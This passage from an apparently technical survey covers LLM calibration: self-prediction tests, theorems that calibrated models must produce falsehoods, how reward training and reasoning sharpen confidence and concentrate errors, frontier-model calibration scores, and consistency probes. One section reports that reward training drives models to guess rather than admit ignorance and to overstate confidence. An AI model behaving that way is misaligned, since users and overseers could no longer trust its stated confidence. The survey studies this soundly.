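A more direct test checks whether models that can predict their own answers are the calibrated ones. Nakkiran and colleagues ran it on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in all three response styles. They sampled 50 replies to every question, reduced each to its final answer, and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, to produce those answers directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to give the answer the model would have reached after reasoning, without doing the reasoning.

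They then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's real answer distribution on 2,000 held-out questions by subtracting the semantic entropy of the model's answers from the adapter's average loss. The difference is zero for a perfect prediction. No step uses the correct answers, so a model scores just as well for confidently predicting its own wrong answers as for predicting its right ones.

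Across the 15 combinations of model and style, those with accurate adapters had low calibration errors. The poorly calibrated ones were the chain-of-thought cases and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences. That last case is the most informative because the adapter test correctly predicted poor calibration, while a simple rule that direct answers are calibrated and reasoned answers aren't would have predicted good calibration. Still, 15 points from one family of models on one dataset can't establish how well the test works elsewhere.

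Model size had no clear effect on calibration among base models that answered directly, and some models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Developers often don't publish training details, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger base models were better calibrated. The results may differ because the earlier studies used the probabilities of single tokens instead of sampling whole answers. A small model can answer fewer questions correctly than a large one and still be well calibrated if it can predict how it will answer.

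*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) objects that these results concern short, single-step answers, and that calibration might not survive in answers with many dependent steps. The objection applies more to the trivia questions than to the mathematics problems, many of which need several steps. But the base models were calibrated on the mathematics problems only when they answered without writing out the steps, so calibration after long reasoning remains in doubt.

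### Calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A calibrated model can still give wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala prove that when a calibrated model generates text without being asked a question, it must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of training documents that state a fact found in no other training document.

Their example of such a fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because no rule would let a model work them out from other facts. Systematic facts, such as $572<120523$, follow from rules that a model can learn, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

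Here, calibration instead compares how often a model writes a statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text it trained on. The statements that a calibrated model writes with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in that text. As with answer classes, different wordings of the same fact count as one statement.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
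- Each document contains at most one fact, and every fact in the training data is true.
- Among plausible statements of the relevant kind, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training data give no clue as to which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be.

Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents $n$. This share estimates how often a new document will contain a fact the model hasn't seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the intuition that the more items turn up only once in a sample, the more unseen items remain to be found. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

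$$\text{falsehood rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements.

If a million documents each describe one person's lunch, and 200,000 of those lunches appear in no other document, then $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.20. With a million false lunch reports for every true one and $\delta=0.01$, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.006, so the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is about 0.19. This means that, with 99% probability, at least 19% of the lunches the model describes never happened. If the model's miscalibration were 0.15, the bound would fall to about 4%, and at 0.20 or more it would be below zero and therefore uninformative.

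About 20% of new documents will describe lunches missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to give unseen lunches about that much of its probability. Nearly all unseen lunches are false, and the model can't tell which are true, so most of that probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala also show that the lower bound on the falsehood rate can't be much higher in general. They construct a model that gives every seen fact one probability and every unseen statement another. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its falsehood rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$.

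For facts that appear many times, the bound is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala think most books and articles fall into this group, because authors and indexes mention each one repeatedly. When a model invents a reference, the cause is therefore more likely to be something like limited capacity, which training could in principle fix without giving up calibration.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the findings on question answering. If someone asked a calibrated base model what Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday, it might spread its probability over dozens of dishes and give none of them more than a few percent. Most of its replies would be false, but its low confidence in each would be accurate, and a user who saw that confidence could ignore the answer. The false replies do harm when the model states one dish as fact.

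### Replies to the theorem

Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make such falsehoods inevitable, since post-training can reduce them while making calibration somewhat worse. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 chart showing that GPT-4's calibration got worse after post-training. The chart only partly supports the point, because it measures confidence on a multiple-choice exam instead of calibration in free writing. They also concede that real facts overlap and real documents contain several facts, which might lower the minimum rate of falsehoods.

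Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a miscalibrated model can avoid falsehoods only if it also stops saying anything new. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model must innovate if there are many facts it has not seen. Under the same assumptions about facts, any model that innovates will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, any model that produces falsehoods must innovate, because the training data are all true and so every falsehood is a new statement. On this account, calibration matters only because it forces a model to go beyond what it has seen.

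Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless for very large training sets unless they assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't depend on training-set size and doesn't need that assumption, so more data alone can't eliminate falsehoods in a model that still innovates. In this framework, though, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on a source full of errors would count as truthful for repeating them, so the theorem is more directly about fidelity to the source than about truth.

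The assumption about unseen statements also limits both results. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly write a sum that no document contains. Real text contains both arbitrary and systematic facts, and neither theorem gives the share of a model's statements that belongs to each kind.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound for a calibrated model rises twice as fast, but these models also became more miscalibrated, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

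They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples, in some cases only 5% of them. This concentrates probability on facts the model has already seen. In tests that included language models fine-tuned on short biographies, the repetition lowered the rate of falsehoods by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. The usual practice of removing duplicates from training data may therefore increase falsehoods, since it makes more facts appear only once.

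## What reward training and reasoning do to the distribution

A base model's training loss penalizes wrong probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, the model instead writes a reply, a grader scores it with a number called the reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader is often a program that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A right answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model was nearly certain of it or reached it by luck.

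### Why maximising reward sharpens answers

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 and its second answer 0.40 on each of 100 questions. The top answer is right on 60 of them and the second on the other 40, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. It is perfectly calibrated. If it gives the top answer with probability $q$, its expected reward per question is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

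The average reward is 0.52 at $q=0.60$ and 0.60 at $q=1$. Reward is highest when the model gives the top answer every time, so its confidence goes to 1 while its accuracy stays at 0.60. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes more generally that training for average reward can leave much of the probability on a single output.

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), developers typically limit how far this kind of training moves a model from where it started. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

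$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The weight $\beta$ determines how much that costs. The best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

This holds because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

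Suppose a question has two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The first answer's weight becomes $0.6\times e^{2}\approx4.43$ and the second's stays at 0.4, so the new probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08. With $\beta=0.25$, the first answer's probability would be about 0.99.

The formula includes the reward for an answer but not whether the answer is true. If the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and a faulty answer key gave the point to Sydney, Sydney's probability would rise to 0.83. Human raters who prefer a familiar answer to a correct one would have the same effect.

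Training with a correct answer key can also make a model overconfident. In the example with 100 questions, the top answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and the second earns 0.4, so training multiplies the odds between them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The model's confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.69 with $\beta=0.5$ and to 0.92 with $\beta=0.1$, while its accuracy stays at 0.60. Sharpening is harmless only if accuracy rises with it, and for that the model must learn which questions belong to which group.

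Some of this damage is reversible. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that started with probability 0.55 ends at 0.77, and one that started at 0.60 ends at 0.92. Their order is unchanged, so a recalibration map could restore the original probabilities. With a very small $\beta$, both end too close to 1 to be distinguished with any practical number of samples.

The same reward discourages a model from admitting ignorance. "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after such training. In its own comparison on factual questions, the main effect was that the more strongly trained models attempted far more questions. It measures calibration error from stated confidence, and only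 on questions that both models attempted, so the measurement excludes the extra guesses.

### Measured changes after reward training

OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 and the Mistral comparison, both described earlier, concern models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness alone and tested it on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with eight samples per problem. The model's accuracy and average confidence both rose during training, but so did its calibration error, which went from 0.312 to 0.362 on a measure called PCE. The error was already large before this run, and training increased it by about a sixth. The result fits the theory, but it covers one small model on one exam, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere. Other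 researchers have tried to improve calibration with rewards that also score the model's confidence.

### Separating reasoning from reward training

Models trained with such rewards usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so their answers may differ from a base model's because of the training, the reasoning or both. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by using Qwen3 models, in which reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. The study ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on five benchmarks. Three contain open-ended mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC), and two are multiple choice (GPQA-Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten). Including four more models from the Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families, the study has 74,944 samples, eight per problem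 for each model and setting.

Althoubi measures whether a model's wrong answers agree with each other. Suppose that in eight replies about Australia's capital, two say Canberra, four Sydney, one Melbourne and one Perth. Majority voting returns Sydney. If the six wrong replies had named six different cities, Canberra would have won with two votes. The collision index is the chance that two wrong replies, drawn at random without replacement, give the same answer. With $n$ wrong replies to a problem, of which $n_a$ give answer $a$,

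$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In this example, the measure is $(4\times3)/(6\times5)=0.40$. It would be 1 if all six wrong replies were Sydney and 0 if they all differed. Althoubi averages the measure over the problems with at least two wrong replies.

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | Model size | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
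| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | +0.130 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | +0.190 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | +0.122 |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | +0.097 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | +0.035 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | +0.431 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | +0.121 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | +0.135 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | +0.147 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | +0.181 |

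The median difference is 0.133. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would point this way with a probability of $2^{-10}$, about 0.001. They aren't fully independent, because they share two models and five sets of problems. Four of the ten confidence intervals also include zero, so the evidence comes more from the consistent direction than from any single comparison.

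Higher accuracy alone could have produced the pattern, because a model that reasons makes fewer errors, and the problems it still gets wrong may be ones with a single tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong replies on 25 problems with reasoning and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both settings produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons was excluded because only seven problems qualified. In the other nine, the index was still higher with reasoning, by a median of 0.124, so the selection of problems explains little of the effect.

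On the open-ended problems, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to count. Multiple choice gives cleaner evidence, since the model had the same four or ten options with and without reasoning, and its wrong answers still agreed with each other more often when it reasoned.

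The other models mostly follow the pattern. Althoubi predicted in advance that on MATH-500 every reasoning model would score above 0.45 and every other model below it. This held for all eight models, counting each Qwen3 model once per setting. On each multiple-choice benchmark, the reasoning model had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings.

The experiment doesn't test reward training, because both settings use the same trained weights. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues that does test it. They found that after reward training, reasoning continued in less varied ways from its branch points. But the study kept only reasoning that led to right answers, so it doesn't show what happens to the errors.

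Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning makes base models underconfident on mathematics. This doesn't contradict Althoubi's finding, because the collision index compares wrong answers only with one another, so a model can give the right answer too little probability and still repeat the same mistake.

### Why voting doesn't get much worse

Majority voting corrected at least as large a share of errors with reasoning as without it, although it would be expected to help less if reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 for the other four. Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models were already right about 96% of the time. Voting corrected 25.0% of the errors with reasoning and 24.9% without it. On the other four benchmarks, the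 shares were 16.3% and 9.1%.

Reasoning makes errors agree, but it offsets this by reducing the number of problems on which that agreement matters. When most of the eight replies are right, the vote is almost certain to be right whether or not the errors agree. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half of the replies were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and on 13.6% with it, a 2.7-fold decrease. The decrease ranged from 1.4-fold on GPQA-Diamond to 6.5-fold on AMC.

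On the remaining hard problems, wrong replies that agree with each other may harm the vote. When one to three of the eight replies were right, the vote found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were so few of these problems that the difference could be due to chance ($p=0.10$).

### Other confidence signals

A natural remedy is to weight each reply's vote by some sign of confidence. Althoubi tried six signals, including a probe, the probability of the answer's tokens and the length of the reply, along with a fitted combination of all six. These seven methods were tested with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

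Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 comparisons. In the roughly 1,000 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may have a small benefit. The study doesn't cover methods that discard doubtful replies before the vote.

Reasoning can also change what a signal indicates. In the fitted combination for the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the probability of the answer's tokens was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it, so with reasoning a high probability counted against the answer being right. As in the grid experiment described earlier, the reasoning has probably settled the answer before the model writes it, so the token probability reflects how firmly the reasoning fixed the answer. The larger model's weight was negative in both settings, so the reversal may be specific to the smaller model.

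Agreement among replies remained the strongest single signal. On the benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was slightly lower with reasoning than without (0.805 against 0.869 for the smaller model, and 0.830 against 0.893 for the larger). The fitted combination did no better than agreement on those benchmarks. It also became poorly calibrated when Althoubi fitted it on one model family and applied it to another. Its calibration error on Olmo 3 was 0.343 when it was fitted on Gemma 3, compared with 0.097 when it was fitted on Olmo 3 itself.

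Reply length predicted correctness well on mathematics, where shorter replies were more often right. Reasoning wasn't the cause, since length's average AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. For the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning, counts of phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness only because they were related to length. Their AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, when Althoubi removed the effect of length.

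Guessing limits every such signal on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, it knows a share $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$, and no signal can have an AUROC above

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions correctly, so $K$ is 0.18 and the limit is about 0.74. Its agreement score was 0.605, which is much closer to this limit than to a maximum of 1.

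### How belief moves as evidence arrives

A model that reasons also has to revise its beliefs when it receives new information. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. The tested model can't see the picture, so it sends questions to a separate vision model. The vision model answers each one five times, and the tested model receives one of the answers with a count of how many of the five agree. The study used multiple-choice questions on which the vision model is unreliable but people using the same procedure can still find the answer.

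The model's instructions were to start with equal probabilities for the options, update them after every answer, and aim for at least 90% confidence before finishing. Nguyen and colleagues then replayed 2,000 conversations, stopping after every answer to ask the model what probabilities it had expressed in its reasoning so far.

For Qwen3.5-122B, the average probability of the right option rose steadily from 0.25 to 0.44 on SeedBench, a set of everyday scenes, and to 0.57 on CVQA, which requires cultural knowledge. For the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only to about 0.32. Yet the smaller model finished with more confidence in its chosen option. Its reported confidence averaged 0.93 when it was wrong and 0.89 when it was right, and it answered only 29 to 43% of the questions in these two sets correctly.

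The smaller model also concentrated its probability on one option sooner. After the vision model's first answer, the smaller model assigned one option a probability above 0.7 in 46% of its SeedBench conversations, compared with 13% for the larger model. In later rounds, 23% of its questions were requests for the vision model to confirm a claim, compared with 15% for the larger model and 13% for people. Such questions produce little new evidence, so the smaller model's confidence could rise without its answers improving.

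One SeedBench question asked how a pair of boots and a pair of jeans were positioned. When a human annotator questioned the vision model, it first answered that the jeans were over the boots (four of five answers agreed), then that the boots were over the jeans (all five agreed). The annotator then asked what was near each item instead, and correctly concluded that they lay side by side. Both language models identified similar contradictions in their own conversations but still chose a wrong option. The agreement count measures how consistently the vision model answers one wording of a question, not how reliable the answer is.

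The models gave these probabilities when looking back on their own reasoning, so the numbers may not match what they would have stated at the time. The 90% target in the prompt probably also raised the final numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues think the smaller model was following that target more than the evidence. But the target can't explain why the smaller model was more confident when wrong, because the prompt was the same in both cases. The comparison also covers only two models, which differ in age as well as size.

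### Calibration of recent frontier models

The largest regular source of calibration figures for commercial models is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reported low accuracy and poor calibration in the best models of the time. The company Scale AI, which helped create the exam, runs a leaderboard for it. As Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains, the readout is the confidence the model states along with its answer. The score is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

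$$\sqrt{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-c_b)^2}$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so two equally full bins with gaps of 0.10 and 0.50 have an RMS error of 0.36 but an ECE of 0.30. At the exam's launch, models had calibration errors above 80 percentage points and accuracies below 10%.

An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026, including these:

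| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

The top models may have lower calibration errors because they answer more accurately, not because they state lower confidence. If every model stated the same high confidence, each extra point of accuracy would remove about one point of error. Gemini's accuracy is 40 points above Llama's and its error is 33 points lower, so accuracy alone could explain the whole improvement. But models do differ in the confidence they state. On Scale AI's leaderboard of August 2025, two models with accuracies of 22% and 20% had errors of 72 and 34 points.

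The choice of questions also makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary ones. The organisers accepted a short-answer question only if several leading models failed it. A model that states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right is calibrated, but on an exam made of the 100 it missed, its calibration error would be 90 points. Newer models were not used in the selection, but they probably share some weaknesses with the models that were. Faults in the answer key add to the measured error. The same article cites an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

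None of the models in the table is its developer's newest. In October 2026, Scale Labs' overview listed an accuracy of 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on a refined subset of the exam but gave no calibration errors. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, but we can't infer the model's stated confidence from it.

Calibration errors measured with other readouts don't belong in the same ranking. Nguyen and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.09 to 0.27 for Qwen3.5-122B on their picture questions, using agreement among five complete runs as the confidence. That is far below Gemini's 50 points, but the two results aren't comparable because the readout, the formula and the questions all differ. For the same reasons, the sampling results for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, described earlier, aren't comparable with its 46 points here.

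## Why a consistent distribution can still be wrong

Coherence tests compare a model's probabilities only with each other, so they can't detect an error that all the probabilities share. Suppose a model assigns probabilities as if the world were like ours except that Australia's capital is Sydney. It gives a probability of 1 to every claim that would be true in that world, such as "Sydney is the capital" and "the Australian parliament meets in Sydney", and 0 to every claim that would be false, such as "Canberra is the capital". These numbers obey every rule of probability because the imagined world contains no contradiction, so the model would pass any coherence test despite being wrong about the capital.

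### What an inconsistency proves

Incoherence, on the other hand, always proves an error. Suppose a model gives a claim $A$ a probability of 0.7 and "not $A$" a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.2. If $A$ is true in a share $q$ of such cases, the two probabilities are off by a combined

$$|0.7-q|+|0.5-(1-q)|\;\ge\;0.2$$

whatever $q$ is. The tester knows this without looking anything up, but doesn't know which number is at fault. If $q$ is 0.7, only the 0.5 is wrong, and if $q$ is 0.5, only the 0.7 is. The 0.2 is also just a minimum. If $A$ is never true, the combined error is 1.2.

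Lowering both numbers by 0.1 reduces the summed Brier score whether or not $A$ is true. The score falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if $A$ is true and from 0.74 to 0.72 if $A$ is false, so nearly all of the error remains when $A$ is false.

The classic argument for coherence illustrates the same point with bets. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.70 to $A$ being true and 0.50 to $A$ being false, and buys a ticket on each at those prices. Each ticket returns 1 if it wins. The model spends 1.20 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.20 whether or not $A$ is true. The bookmaker can guarantee this profit without knowing anything about $A$, which is impossible against a coherent model. The coherent model that is certain Sydney is the capital of Australia would still pay 1 for a worthless ticket on Sydney, but the bookmaker would have to know the capital to be sure of a profit. Coherence therefore prevents only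 the losses that logic alone guarantees.

### Beliefs that change over time

The rules of probability also constrain how beliefs may change. A model's present belief should equal the average of the beliefs it can expect to hold later:

$$\mathbb E\,[\,p_{\text{later}}\mid\text{what the model knows now}\,]=p_{\text{now}}$$

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. An example is the probability of heads for the untossed coin in the experiment on the weight of beliefs. An ideal observer starts at 1/2. After one toss, the probability becomes 2/3 if the coin lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails, so the average is still 1/2. The probability will change, but nobody can predict in which direction. If a model's probability is 0.60 but its expected value after the next piece of evidence is 0.70, it should already be 0.70. Otherwise a bookmaker could buy a ticket from the model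 for 0.60 now and sell it back later for 0.70 on average.

The model that is certain of Sydney passes this test too, because its belief never moves.

It is hard to test whether real models keep their beliefs, because a model that knows the answers will also look consistent. If it answers 95% of questions correctly before reading some extra text and 95% after, it must give the same answer at least 90% of the time. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. However, the models with that training also made more logical errors, so keeping a belief and reasoning correctly from it are partly separate abilities.

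### Asking the same question again and again

A model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so repeating a question shouldn't shift its answer distribution in a predictable direction. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question in a single reply. They told the model to draw each letter independently from its own beliefs, but its input for each letter included all the earlier ones. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the exact probabilities at every step. If the martingale condition holds, the distribution for the tenth answer, averaged over many lists, is the same as the distribution for the first.

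The condition failed at the start of the list. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers steady the later ones by summarizing the model's uncertainty, but they don't claim to know the mechanism. Even after the averages settled, the condition could still have failed in individual lists if the deviations cancelled out.

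They reduced the drift in two ways. One was seeding, which means asking the question separately a few times in the ordinary way and placing those answers at the head of the list. The other was fine-tuning with a consistency loss. Let $\hat p^{(k)}(a)$ be the estimated probability that the answer $k$ steps ahead is $a$. For pairs of steps with $k_1<k_2$, training minimises the average of

$$-\sum_a \hat p^{(k_2)}(a)\,\ln \hat p^{(k_1)}(a)$$

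and treats the later distribution as a fixed target. If a model starts at 0.60 for Sydney and settles at 0.80, training pulls the 0.60 up toward 0.80. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so the method would strengthen a belief in Sydney exactly as it would one in Canberra.

Both methods made the distributions steadier, and combining them worked best. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, ARC Challenge science questions, and TinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU. The seeded versions used five answers.

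| Method | Accuracy (%): CommonsenseQA, ARC, TinyMMLU | Calibration error: CommonsenseQA, ARC, TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single answer | 78.0, 80.5, 61.2 | 0.107, 0.125, 0.246 |
| List, no seeding | 50.0, 62.6, 46.0 | 0.127, 0.162, 0.176 |
| List, seeded | 78.0, 80.7, 61.2 | 0.197, 0.126, 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned and seeded | 77.0, 80.5, 62.2 | 0.067, 0.085, 0.157 |

The unseeded lists also settle on a stable distribution, but they are 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than ordinary answers. A model can evidently settle on a worse distribution than the one it started with. Starting the list with five ordinary answers restores the accuracy, probably because the model continues their pattern. Fine-tuning then changes accuracy little.

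In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can satisfy the martingale condition and still be badly calibrated. Fine-tuning with seeding gave a lower calibration error than ordinary answering in all six combinations of two models and three question sets, by between 0.002 and 0.089. But less drift didn't reliably mean better calibration. Seeding raised Llama's error on CommonsenseQA from 0.127 to 0.197. With Olmo 3 7B on TinyMMLU, the error was 0.094 for the unseeded lists and 0.299 for the fine-tuned and seeded version. Each test used only 100 to 200 questions, so some of these differences may be chance. The results support a weaker claim than the paper's lay summary, which says that the stabilised distributions drastically improve calibration.

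### Probes trained on consistency alone

The same gap between coherence and truth affects attempts to find a model's beliefs in its activations without an answer key. Burns and colleagues proposed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). It uses pairs such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". A probe gives the claim a number $p^+$ and its negation a number $p^-$, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

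$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two numbers sum to 1, as coherence requires. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

This loss is zero whenever the probe gives one statement in each pair a 1 and the other a 0, no matter which gets the 1. With 100 pairs there are $2^{100}$ ways to do that, and only one of them matches the truth. The probe can learn only those that correspond to a fairly simple pattern in the activations, but truth needn't be the only such pattern. A probe that detects the word "not" has zero loss. So does a probe that detects what most people believe, and it might well accept that Sydney is the capital. In general, for any property $Q$ that a claim $x$ can have,

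$$P(x\text{ and }Q)+P(\text{not }x\text{ or not }Q)=1$$

If $Q$ is "commonly believed", a probe for "true and commonly believed" passes the test just as well as a probe for "true".

Burns and colleagues tried to keep their probes from detecting the word "not" by averaging the activations for claims and for negations separately, then subtracting each group's average from its members. This doesn't always work. On LLaMA 30B, with simple factual statements and their negations, such probes reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In some layers, the probes had learned to tell which statement contained the negation. Burns and colleagues had often measured over 80% accuracy on other models and texts, so the method can find something close to truth, but a low loss doesn't show that it has. These models are long out of date, but the argument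 about the loss applies to any model.

Even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't measure the model's degree of belief. Answers of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe toward certainty however uncertain the model is.

### High agreement on wrong answers

Agreement among samples is a different kind of consistency from coherence, but it doesn't guarantee correctness either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

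The largest test is *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which reanalyses 265,000 samples that 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. They ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions with four options) and on AIME mathematics problems. Each entry in the data contains 50 samples for one question. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between agreement among these samples and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

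On GPQA, the largest model agreed with itself the most, and its agreement carried the least information:

| Model | Majority answer right | Entries with agreement of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of all entries and on 48% of those with high agreement, so agreement among its samples was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. For the mini model with written reasoning, the error rate fell from 42% on all entries to 28% on those with high agreement.

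The data have several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. Ding therefore ran GPT-4.1 and the mini model again on 48 of the questions, with known versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples each. The rerun confirmed that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more without being more accurate. Both models were right on 48% of the questions, but GPT-4.1's agreement averaged 0.89 and the mini model's 0.82. GPT-4.1's calibration error was also higher (0.41 against 0.34), but that difference could be due to chance with so few questions.

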